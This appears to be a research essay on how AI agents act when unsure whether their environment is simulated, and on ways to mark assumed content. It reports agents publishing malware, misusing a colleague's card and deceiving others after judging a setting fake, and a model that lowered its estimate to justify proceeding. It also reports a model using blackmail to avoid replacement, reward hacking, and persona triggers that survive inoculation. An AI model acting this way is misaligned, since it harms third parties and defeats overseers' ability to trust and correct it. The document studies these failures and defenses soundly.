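This is weaker evidence against indifference than it seems, because the models in the replication were right. The environment was simulated, and a language model wrote the human messages in it. A careful model that had correctly detected this might reasonably behave differently from one on the real internet, but a model looking for an excuse would write the same sentence. The replication therefore can't separate good detection from rationalization. Being right in a test also doesn't show that a model can tell a simulation from the real internet, since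 Mythos 5 said much the same thing on the real internet.

The same problem makes the newer models' improvement hard to interpret. They were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the environment was fake, and less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. But in AISI's test, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they would behave well. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from recognizing the test. AISI had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% correctly said that its tool results were fabricated.

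Replaying the original transcripts partly avoids the confound, because they contain traces of the real internet. Anthropic gave other models Mythos 5's transcript up to just before it committed to publishing the package, and had them continue for one turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every run and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. On the internal model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. These models were also continuing another model's work, and a single turn is weak evidence of what they would do over thirty hours.

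### Outside review

Nearly all the evidence comes from the organizations involved. Anthropic studied its own models, and AISI studied an incident in its own tests and shared findings with Anthropic. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. METR was to have access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

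METR does not appear to have published its findings by 5 December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a short assessment based solely on an internal risk report from August, not the incident investigation. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review. Anthropic has published a redacted transcript of its Mythos 5 incident. In July it said that it could not yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organizations.

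## Acting when it is unclear whether a situation is real

An agent that can't tell a real server from a practice copy still has to do something, even if that is only to stop. It can choose sensibly without knowing which it is, as long as it has an honest estimate of how likely the server is to be real and some idea of the consequences of a wrong guess.

### The threshold

Say an act brings a benefit b if the setting is simulated and does harm h if it is real, while doing nothing is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability that the setting is real, the expected value of the act is

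(1 − p) × b − p × h,

which is above zero only if

p < b / (b + h).

The backup example followed the same rule. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 4, the agent could delete the original only if the probability of a corrupt copy was below 1/5. The harm of attacking a stranger's computer is far greater than the benefit of finishing an exercise. With b = 1 and h = 100, the probability that the target is real must be below 1/101, or about 1%, so an agent that is only 95% sure its target is simulated should not attack it.

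The values of the benefit b and the harm h are guesses, since no common unit exists for comparing a captured flag with a stolen database. But a larger h only lowers the limit on how probable it can be that the situation is real if the agent is to act. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the agent has to be 99.9% sure that the situation is not real before acting.

### The 5% answer

While Mythos 5 was trying to publish its malicious package, Anthropic paused the transcript at action 81 and asked the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the target was real infrastructure belonging to someone else. The model answered 5. It cited a security certificate it judged to be fake and a clock it judged to be simulated, but allowed a small chance that a proxy was intercepting its connection.

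Anthropic then pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding when it saw a 5% chance that the target was real. The model replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that its actual estimate was 1 to 2% or less.

With h = 100, the act has an expected value of −4.05 at a probability of 5%, −1.02 at 2% and −0.01 at 1%. So even the revised estimate satisfies the rule only if the probability is below 1%, which the words "or less" allow. An estimate of 5% would satisfy the rule only if the harm were less than 19 times the benefit.

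The way the estimate changed is a bigger problem than its size. To justify lowering its estimate from 5% to 1%, the model needed evidence about five times as likely in a simulation as on the real internet, but all it received between its two answers was Anthropic's question, which contained no such evidence. If an agent lowers p whenever the rule would otherwise forbid an action, it could do anything while appearing to follow the rule, because some value of p is low enough to excuse any harm.

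People also give careless first answers, and a second answer can be more accurate, so one exchange can't show which happened here. But honest second thoughts should sometimes raise an estimate, and under this kind of questioning Mythos 5 switched to certainty far more often than it held back. Its answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible real harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and 13% otherwise. Whether an operator reads the answer doesn't affect whether the target is real, so I wouldn't trust this model to tell 1% from 2%.

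The model also argued, more convincingly, that it was only registering a throwaway account, which wasn't the harmful act itself, and that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity checks. A less harmful step has a higher limit, so if registering the account did a harm of 5, the limit would be 1/6, or about 17%, and 5% would be acceptable. But the account was useful only for publishing the package. An agent that judges each step separately can reach the harmful one with everything prepared and be strongly inclined to finish. In the original run, where nobody had asked for such a promise, the model needed a phone number to register an email address and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one.

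Agents also argue their doubts away in ordinary office work. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents divided up tasks on behalf of employees in a simulated company. Two employees privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them. Their agents had instructions to keep such things private, but other agents kept asking them for reasons. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims, and 20 of these had recognized in their reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of the 20 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true.

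In a variant with stricter confidentiality, Taraz and colleagues told the agents never to lie on Alice's behalf. About 30 in 100 still made false claims, but the number that did so without acknowledging the falsehood rose from 9 to 16. This increase is small and may be due to chance. If it is real, giving an agent a 1% limit might lead it to report lower probabilities without making it more careful. A separate instance that sees the evidence but not the task would probably give a more honest estimate, since such instances judged most of Mythos 5's evidence to be real.

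### Finding out, or stopping

An agent at 5% can also investigate. With a perfect test, it would act only in a simulation, for an expected value of 0.95 minus the cost of the test. Now say the test always recognizes a simulation but mistakes the real internet for one with probability e. If the agent acts whenever the test says "simulated", the expected value is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × e × 100 = 0.95 − 5e.

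This is above zero only if e is below 19%. The internal research model's long investigation reached the wrong answer in 75% of reruns. At that error rate the expected value is −2.8, so the agent would do better to stop without investigating.

Asking the operator is usually the better way to find out whether a situation is real, because it takes little effort and doesn't affect anyone else's systems. But the recorded attacks took place in runs of 10 to 34 hours without a human turn, and an agent that asks a question in such a run may get no answer. It should then stop, because if the setting was simulated, stopping only leaves an exercise unfinished.

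Agents need a way to stop, though, and it helps to provide it early. Anthropic's penalty-free exit command always worked when the internal model had just lost its target. Later, when the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time.

### Treating every setting as real

If an agent's estimate of whether a situation is real can be easily swayed, it may be better for its actions not to depend on that estimate. An agent with an as-if-real policy may suspect that its surroundings are fake, but it does only what would be acceptable if they were real. It therefore gains nothing by persuading itself that they are fake. Tests of such an agent would also be more informative, because it would behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

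The policy amounts to setting p to 1, which is wasteful when the agent has good reason to be confident. If the true probability is 0.1%, refusing an act with b = 1 and h = 100 gives up about 0.9 in expected value. The policy is worthwhile if wrongly confident agents would otherwise do enough harm, through frequent or severe mistakes, to outweigh many such small losses.

Critics can object that security tests need offensive acts, because developers can't learn what attacks an agent is capable of if it refuses to attack anything. Anthropic's misuse filters would have stopped all three of the main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. But Anthropic leaves these filters off in security tests because they flag so much.

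But an agent that acts as if the situation is real can still attack the machine named in its instructions, as human testers do with the owner's permission, while refusing to publish malware on a public registry. This answers most of the objection, but the agent could still fail a legitimate exercise. Mythos 5 had read that a user of its fictional target would regularly install a Python package that didn't exist yet, and Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing that package was the intended solution. If it was, an agent that refused to publish it would fail. The designers could prevent this by building a mock registry and naming it as a permitted target, which seems worth the effort. They would have to name the right registry, because a false statement about permission would mislead this agent as easily as any other.

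Caution also has drawbacks in everyday work, and Anthropic at one point decided they were too great. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It trained another version without these tasks and penalized unnecessary questions. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier, and employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 behave worse, and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

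The first version was less usable for some reason, so the case doesn't show that caution has no downside. The two versions differed in more than one way, so the penalty on questions may explain part of the difference. But an agent that treats a setting as real can still act in it. In the backup example, it would run the check and then delete the original, as a competent administrator would.

A harmful act in a true simulation hurts nobody, but an agent's habits can carry over to other settings. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. This variant attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. This is only indirect evidence, because the attacks were also simulated and cheating for a score is different from excusing harm as unreal.

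Some useful actions are acceptable only because they hurt nobody. For example, a company may want an agent to wipe a practice database to see how fast the staff can restore it. An agent that always treated situations as real would have to refuse. I think agents should therefore treat situations as real by default, but make an exception when someone has checked that the database is a copy. A statement in the prompt isn't enough, because all four of Anthropic's incidents began with a false statement in the prompt.

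### Why a model might lean towards "simulated"

Agents learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Many of these tasks take place on mock websites and practice machines, so a model that guesses it is in a simulation during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards assuming a situation is simulated whenever they are uncertain.

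Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's past settings was real, and it now sees evidence ten times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The probability that the setting is real rises only to about 1%, roughly the limit for h = 100. For an agent half of whose past settings were real, the same evidence would raise the probability to 91%. The first agent goes wrong by applying a base rate from training where that rate no longer holds, not by reasoning badly.

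Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It found this in about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's episodes. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution because of flaws in the environment. The model made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other people's accounts. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

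The table shows how common such episodes were in certain computer and website tasks late in each model's training. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate, 0.65%, early in its training.

| Model | Share of episodes late in training |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.022% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.074% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.081% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.089% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | 0.21% |

In all these episodes, the models correctly guessed that the websites and applications were mock-ups, but they wrongly concluded from this that anything was allowed.

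These figures don't support the simple explanation that training rewarded the excuse. The rate in Mythos 5 fell by more than three quarters during training. Opus 5 had a higher rate than Mythos 5 late in training, yet it behaved much better in the replications. Training could still have taught the models to expect simulations without rewarding bad behaviour in simulations, but Anthropic hasn't tested this and has found no single root cause.

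*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) gives some evidence that training changes this expectation. Before the experiment's training, the model already called essentially every episode an evaluation when asked. Fine-tuning lowered the rate sharply, and reinforcement learning then raised it again, though not to its original level.

### When suspecting a test improves conduct

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reports evidence against the assumption behind the as-if-real policy, that agents behave better when they take a situation to be real. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 played a company's email agent that was about to be replaced and knew of an executive's affair. Anthropic told the model to work out first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model called the scenario real in 21.4% of 500 samples and an evaluation in 64.8%, and abstained in the rest. It used blackmail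 in 55.1% of the samples where it called the scenario real and in 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation.

That is about 59 of 107 samples against 21 of 324, so chance does not explain the difference. But the model chose its own verdict, and whatever led it to call the scenario real may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. To isolate the verdict's effect, researchers could write the verdict into the model's reasoning, as Anthropic later did with the internal research model.

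In the 2026 replications, by contrast, models did severe harm only after calling at least part of the setting fake. Different models and tasks may explain some of this difference, but I think the main reason is that the two kinds of test differ in when harmful action benefits the agent. An agent that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced achieves its aim only if the replacement is real, and if the scenario is a test, someone is probably watching for blackmail. In a capture-the-flag exercise, capturing the flag counts even in a simulation, and an agent may assume that its examiners want it to attack. The threshold formula fits only the second case, because it places the benefit in the simulated setting.

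If this is right, an agent that suspects a test will do whatever it thinks will pass the test. In *Trilemma*, Alice and Carol were avoiding their colleague Bob, and one agent reasoned that the test "probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly". That reasoning gives the agent a reason to keep the secret, but no reason to be honest.

Suspecting a test made no clear difference to deception in that experiment. Among the agents of Alice and Carol, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test deceived the others (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness of one (74%). Most of this gap came from two DeepSeek models, which supplied 31 of the 41 suspicious agents and deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test. Taraz and colleagues think their data rule out a large effect. I'm less sure they rule out a large increase, because the odds of deceiving were 1.7 times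 as high among the suspicious agents, with a rough 95% interval of about 0.7 to 4.3. A large decrease looks unlikely, so developers shouldn't count on suspicion to keep agents honest.

Training a model to behave well in one test may not improve its conduct in others. When Anthropic trained a model to behave well in dilemmas resembling the blackmail scenario, misconduct fell in the blackmail evaluation but not in automated audits that the training hadn't covered.

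### Suspicions that go unstated

All these comparisons group agents by what they wrote. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so, and acting on that recognition. A model can do any of these without the others.

What models write can also overstate or understate their awareness of being tested. In *Trilemma*, an automated judge picked out 3,768 sentences that seemed to show awareness of a test, but a second check found that agents treated the world as constructed in only 38% of them. Most of the rest were accurate remarks by agents about being agents, such as "I'm event-driven."

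Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. When asked, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Someone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

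In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether a simple probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary user requests using the activations of six open-weight models. At the best layer, it did so better than chance in every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses expressed no awareness of being tested, and the probe's score hardly predicted which responses did express it. The test prompts came from published benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the probe may partly have detected a difference in style.

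To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognized a test, while keeping any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They tried three kinds of tool for reading activations, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

For agents, even the symbol is a poor guide. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 0.2% of responses to scenarios from Anthropic's 2025 study. Adding a statement to the system prompt that those scenarios were an evaluation raised the figure only to 0.4%.

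## Marking assumed content in text and in training

An agent would have to guess less if people who know which content is real and which is assumed marked it for the model. The marks in this section only inform the model. An agent that has read the word "suppose" can still delete a real file, so a mark helps only as far as the model acts on it.

### A sentence in the prompt

The simplest mark is a sentence such as "this is hypothetical". Models have learned from ordinary text how people treat a premise that follows such words. Such a label can work well for a single question, as "Example:" did when Zhu, Li and Liu put it before false statements.

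Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something closer to a supposition by telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that a false claim was true and to answer all questions accordingly. The model did so when asked directly, but much less often when also told to scrutinize its own reasoning. This was a failure for the researchers, who wanted to implant beliefs, but it is how a supposition should work for an administrator, since the model reasons from the premise and can still give it up.

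In the same study, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each false claim, presenting it as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the best one. Models with these prompts often abandoned the claim when a second model argued against it, but they used it consistently in practical tasks unless it was blatantly false. For example, the researchers tested the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F by asking for smart oven code. A model can apparently act on a claim without holding it firmly. Because the prompts presented the claims as true, these results show what may happen when a supposition is no longer marked as one.

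Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims in the system prompt inside a tag labelled "facts". They counted how often Qwen3-8B acted on a claim without mentioning, in its answer or its chain of thought, that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions the rate was 9%. The model often went along with the claims, but it almost always named the prompt as their source. Naming the source resembles labelling a claim as an assumption, but it doesn't imply that the model will refrain from acting on the claim. In other tests, small models often acted as if they believed claims in an ordinary system prompt.

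Training removed most of this attribution. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each document's claim in the tag before it. On claims the model had never seen, the rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When a tagged claim was false, the original model's activations showed signs of words such as "false" and "wrong", but the trained model's barely did. So training can change whether a model treats a passage as something it has merely been told. Developers could presumably train a tag with the opposite effect, so that the model reasons from its contents but never acts on them.

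### Delimiters and reserved tokens

A sentence can show where a supposition starts but rarely where it ends. Delimiters, strings placed before and after a passage, show both. In tests by Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, delimiters helped nearly every model keep a user's remark out of pasted text. The test was a short editing task, so this result is probably a best case.

Anyone can type an ordinary delimiter. If a document the agent opens contains the closing string, the model may treat the rest of the document as real. Developers can avoid this with a reserved token that their software never produces from typed text. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added such a token, named for quarantine, to a model's vocabulary. Developers can also stop the model from generating the token, so it can't place itself in the marked context. The drawback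 is that the model must be trained to understand a new token.

### Ranked roles

Developers train models to follow the instruction from the higher-ranked role when two instructions conflict. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and web pages and tool outputs are usually at the bottom.

The instruction hierarchy can't mark a supposition, because an administrator's premises and reports have the same rank. It is more useful as a safeguard. If the system message forbids deleting any original until the log shows a pass, a supposition in a user's message shouldn't override that rule.

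However, models don't always follow high-ranking instructions. In experiments by Gupta, Saha and colleagues, safety reminders in the standing instructions nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls by Gemma 3 27B but had much less effect on those by Qwen3-14B.

Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident suggest that a message's rank matters. The operator's message forbidding access, sent in the user's turn, stopped the model completely, while the notice on the company's site, which came as tool output, did not. But the operator's message was also more forceful, so the same words would need to be tested in each role to show how much rank itself contributes. Low-ranked text can work too, since one line of tool output saying that a host was live on the public internet always kept Mythos 5 off its original route.

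### Separate embeddings

Role tags surround words without changing them, but *ASIDE* (2025) marks the words themselves. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and *ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees while leaving those of instructions unchanged. If an embedding had only two numbers, the rotation would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular. The model's first layer therefore receives different numbers for "delete" in a document than for "delete" in an instruction.

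In several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this separated instructions from data much better than the standard design, without making the models less useful. Even without defensive prompts or safety training, it also made them more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. The tests covered only single exchanges, which are much shorter than an agent's sessions.

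A developer could try giving supposed content its own rotation, but the software would first have to identify which tokens are supposed. That is easy for a file but hard for "suppose the check has passed and say what you would do next", which combines a premise and an instruction. If the model then writes "deletion is safe" because of the supposition, that sentence also needs the mark, and rotating the premise doesn't add it. Suppes's rules pass labels from premises to conclusions, but here the model or the software would have to track which conclusions depend on the supposition.

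### How a mark fades

To measure how long one mark lasted, Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a user message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last item in the context | 90% |
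| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Most of the loss came with the first turn, and the decline then slowed. Three turns are too few to tell whether it levels off, and this model published its package more than 1,300 actions after committing to the plan.

Anthropic attributes the fading to momentum, the model's tendency to continue whatever it has been doing, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The experiment's design may add to the effect. If the turns after the reminder were copied unchanged from the original run, the model was reading a record of itself ignoring the reminder, which could encourage it to continue. In a live run, it would usually have stopped right after the reminder. Inserting the same number of turns of unrelated work would help separate the effects of momentum and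 distance.

The administrator's supposition poses one problem that the reminder doesn't. When the administrator first says "suppose the check has passed", the agent has no deletion to carry out, so its behavior doesn't show whether it noticed the word "suppose". That becomes clear only forty steps later, when someone asks it to finish the migration.

Summaries add a different risk, because they rewrite the mark that labels content as assumed rather than pushing it further back in the context. Mythos 5's context was summarized twice, and its stated view of whether it might be affecting real systems jumped each time, in opposite directions. A harness could protect the mark by copying it word for word into every summary and repeating it before risky steps.

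### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also mark content while they train a model. Training examples sometimes teach a useful skill along with a bad habit, and removing the habit from the data may be expensive or impossible. Inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, leaves the bad answers in place and adds an instruction to produce them. Developers remove the instruction after training, hoping the model has learned to misbehave only when instructed to.

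Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with reward hacking. They trained the base model Qwen 2 7B on simple Python problems, each with one test that the solution had to pass. Every training answer cheated by hard-coding the value the test expected. The inoculated version used the same answers, but its prompts asked for such cheating, for instance by requesting code that would pass the given test and fail on all other inputs.

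The researchers then gave the models new problems without that instruction. They counted a solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the visible one. Averaged over five training runs, the inoculated models wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than the model trained without the instruction. With two of the four inoculation prompts, they outperformed the original model, although they were trained only on solutions that cheated. Wichers and colleagues think the examples still taught the model to follow instructions and write valid Python.

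Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts doesn't alone explain the effect. Training on the plain examples and asking for a general solution only at test time also did worse than every inoculation prompt.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. Training adjusts a model according to a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% probability of answering a maths question in Spanish. The loss on a Spanish answer is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If the prompt says "You always speak in Spanish" and the probability is already 90%, the loss is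 only about 0.1, so training changes the model little. In the actual experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

A smaller model was also taught that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" then worked about as well as directly stating that the model speaks Spanish, which suggests that the prompt works through what the model associates with it. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

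The Python experiment fits this explanation less well. In most of the other settings that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training inoculated better against it. But in the Python experiment, none of the prompts made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training, or the instruction may have made cheating more likely, but not enough for it to appear in the samples.

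The method has practical limits too. Developers have to know which habit they want to exclude. Small changes in wording matter, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery of users much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Preliminary results suggest that longer training weakens the protection. Two of the six models also complied more often with requests to misbehave.

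### When the label becomes a trigger

Removing the instruction after training doesn't remove what the model has learned to do under it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When they asked the model its name using the unusual answer format from those examples, it said Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten inoculated versions with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten rarely or never gave the name without that prompt, but gave it almost every time with the prompt.

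Related prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some versions and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" revived it. A second inoculation prompt worked better because only very similar wording brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that revive more of the suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts does.

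Training a model on its own answers helps somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the exact inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. When the model had been trained on its own answers, harmless prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers.

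O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid accidental triggers by using the quarantine token, a mark with no everyday meaning. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave inside the quarantine context and behave well outside it, then trained it to give dangerous advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave such advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had not seen the documents. Misalignment on other tests was 0.17, compared with 0.41. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on dangerous advice and about as well on the other tests. The benefit of the quarantine method did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model, and prompts that merely resembled the training prompt still brought back some of the bad behaviour.

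These experiments suggest that training agents to behave differently in simulations and in real tasks is risky. If a model learns that reckless acts are acceptable when the prompt calls the network simulated, it may also act recklessly in a real task whose prompt uses similar wording, even if the prompt says that the network is *not* simulated. The experiments mostly measured what models wrote, so the effect on tool calls needs separate tests.

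### Training text labelled as false

A related question is whether a model can be trained on a falsehood labeled as false without coming to believe it. Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama on text written in character changed its truth probe scores very little. But Slocum and colleagues found that documents presenting a false claim as fact can change a model's beliefs much more deeply. They trained Llama on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Unless a claim contradicted basic knowledge, the model usually defended it in debate and used it in distantly related estimates.

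Each document began with a special tag, which was absent when the researchers questioned the model. The tag didn't indicate whether the document was true. It made the model less likely to bring up the claim where it didn't belong, but hardly weakened the model's belief in it. Belief also fell only slightly when the researchers told the model after training that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense.

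A disclaimer inside each document might not prevent this. A model learns from a document by predicting its words, so a document that repeats a claim trains the model to produce that claim, even with a disclaimer.

A label that states the claim itself may limit the damage better. When Sutradhar and Roger put a tag stating the claim before each document, the model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on untagged documents about a single claim lost much of that ability. The tagged training also included true claims and ordinary conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

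### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Training can also target how a model responds to a mark. Anthropic tested whether tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle reduce biased reasoning. It continued Mythos 5's training in two ways from the same midway checkpoint, then tested both resulting models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. Another model graded the severity of the bias from 1 (best) to 10.

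| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway checkpoint | about 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment tasks | about 2.8 | 2 |
| Released model | about 4.1 | 4 |

Biased reasoning fell by 2.4 points in the version trained with the extra tasks, but it also fell in the released model, so the extra tasks can account for at most about 1.3 points of the improvement. Some of those 1.3 points may instead come from the penalty on unnecessary questions in the released model's training, which could have made that model more likely to continue when in doubt.

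Keeping a supposition apart from the facts is a different skill from accepting a blocked task, but developers could build similar tasks to train it. For example, they could ask an agent what it would do if a check had passed, give it a working delete command, and reward it only for answering in words. They would have to vary the wording a great deal, or the agent might learn to respond only to one phrase.

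Less biased reasoning doesn't guarantee safe actions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had mean scores of about 1.7 and 1.6 on Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, but each did severe harm in about a third of the simulated capture-the-flag runs.

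## Enforcing the mark outside the model

A model's tool calls do nothing until the harness executes them, so developers can put the mark in the harness, where errors in the model's reasoning can't remove it. The harness can label assumed content and refuse calls that depend on it. It can also give the agent only simulated tools while the agent works through a hypothetical case, or hold back the agent's changes until a separate step makes them final.

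### Labels that follow data

Information-flow control is a security technique in which software labels data, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before a sensitive operation. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft built two such systems, CaMeL and FIDES, to defend agents against prompt injection.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never sees the emails or web pages that the program processes. A quarantined model with no tools reads that material and returns values, such as a client's name. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and before each tool call it checks these records against the tool's policy (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026).

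FIDES keeps the usual agent loop and adds labels to it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it works:

1. When a tool returns data, the software labels the data as trusted or untrusted.
2. When the model writes something, the software gives it the combined label of everything in the context, because nobody can tell exactly which parts influenced the model.
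3. When the model requests a tool call, the software compares the call's label with that tool's policy. A bank transfer, for example, may require a trusted label.

Under these rules alone, one untrusted email in the context would block every later transfer. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it.

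Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. Label checks stopped every attack, but agents using them completed fewer tasks, even when they were not under attack. Girrens and Wang found a similar drop in completed tasks with SPA, a 2026 successor. The averages in the first two rows below weight AgentDojo's four environments equally.

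| System | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% |
| SPA, single requests | 53% | 29% |
| SPA, linked requests | 63% | 35% |

CaMeL's checks also reduce how many tasks it completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching them on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Their own agent, which always checks labels, did about as well as CaMeL without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, so how much checking reduces task completion depends a good deal on the agent's design.

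SPA is the most relevant of these systems to suppositions because its labels last from one request to the next. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. The saved invoice keeps its label, and the software checks the whole payment plan before any tool runs. This checking reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% on linked requests and to zero on single requests.

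### Where the software refuses the deletion

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES would stop the deletion in the backup example as it stands. Both label data by origin, and the supposition comes from the administrator, whose messages FIDES trusts by default.

Developers would have to add assumption labels. FIDES has room for them, since its main formal requirement is a consistent way of combining labels, and sets of suppositions combine easily. Someone also has to identify the supposition, perhaps by typing it into a separate field. The migration would then go like this:

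| Event | Label | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator enters "the backup check has passed" as a supposition. | {check passed} | Stores the label with the sentence |
| The agent answers that it would delete the original. | {check passed} | Shows the answer |
| Forty steps later, the agent tries to finish the migration and calls the delete tool. | {check passed} | Refuses, because this tool requires an empty label |
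| The agent calls the backup check. | {check passed} | Runs it, because this tool accepts any label |
| The check program reports a pass for the current copy. | { } | Records the pass and removes {check passed} from earlier labels |
| The agent calls the delete tool again. | { } | Deletes the original |

The software still refuses if the harness shortens the conversation and drops the word "suppose", because the summary inherits the label {check passed} from the text it replaces. The agent also can't remove the label by writing that the check has passed, because that sentence inherits {check passed} too. If the check fails, the label stays and the software keeps refusing.

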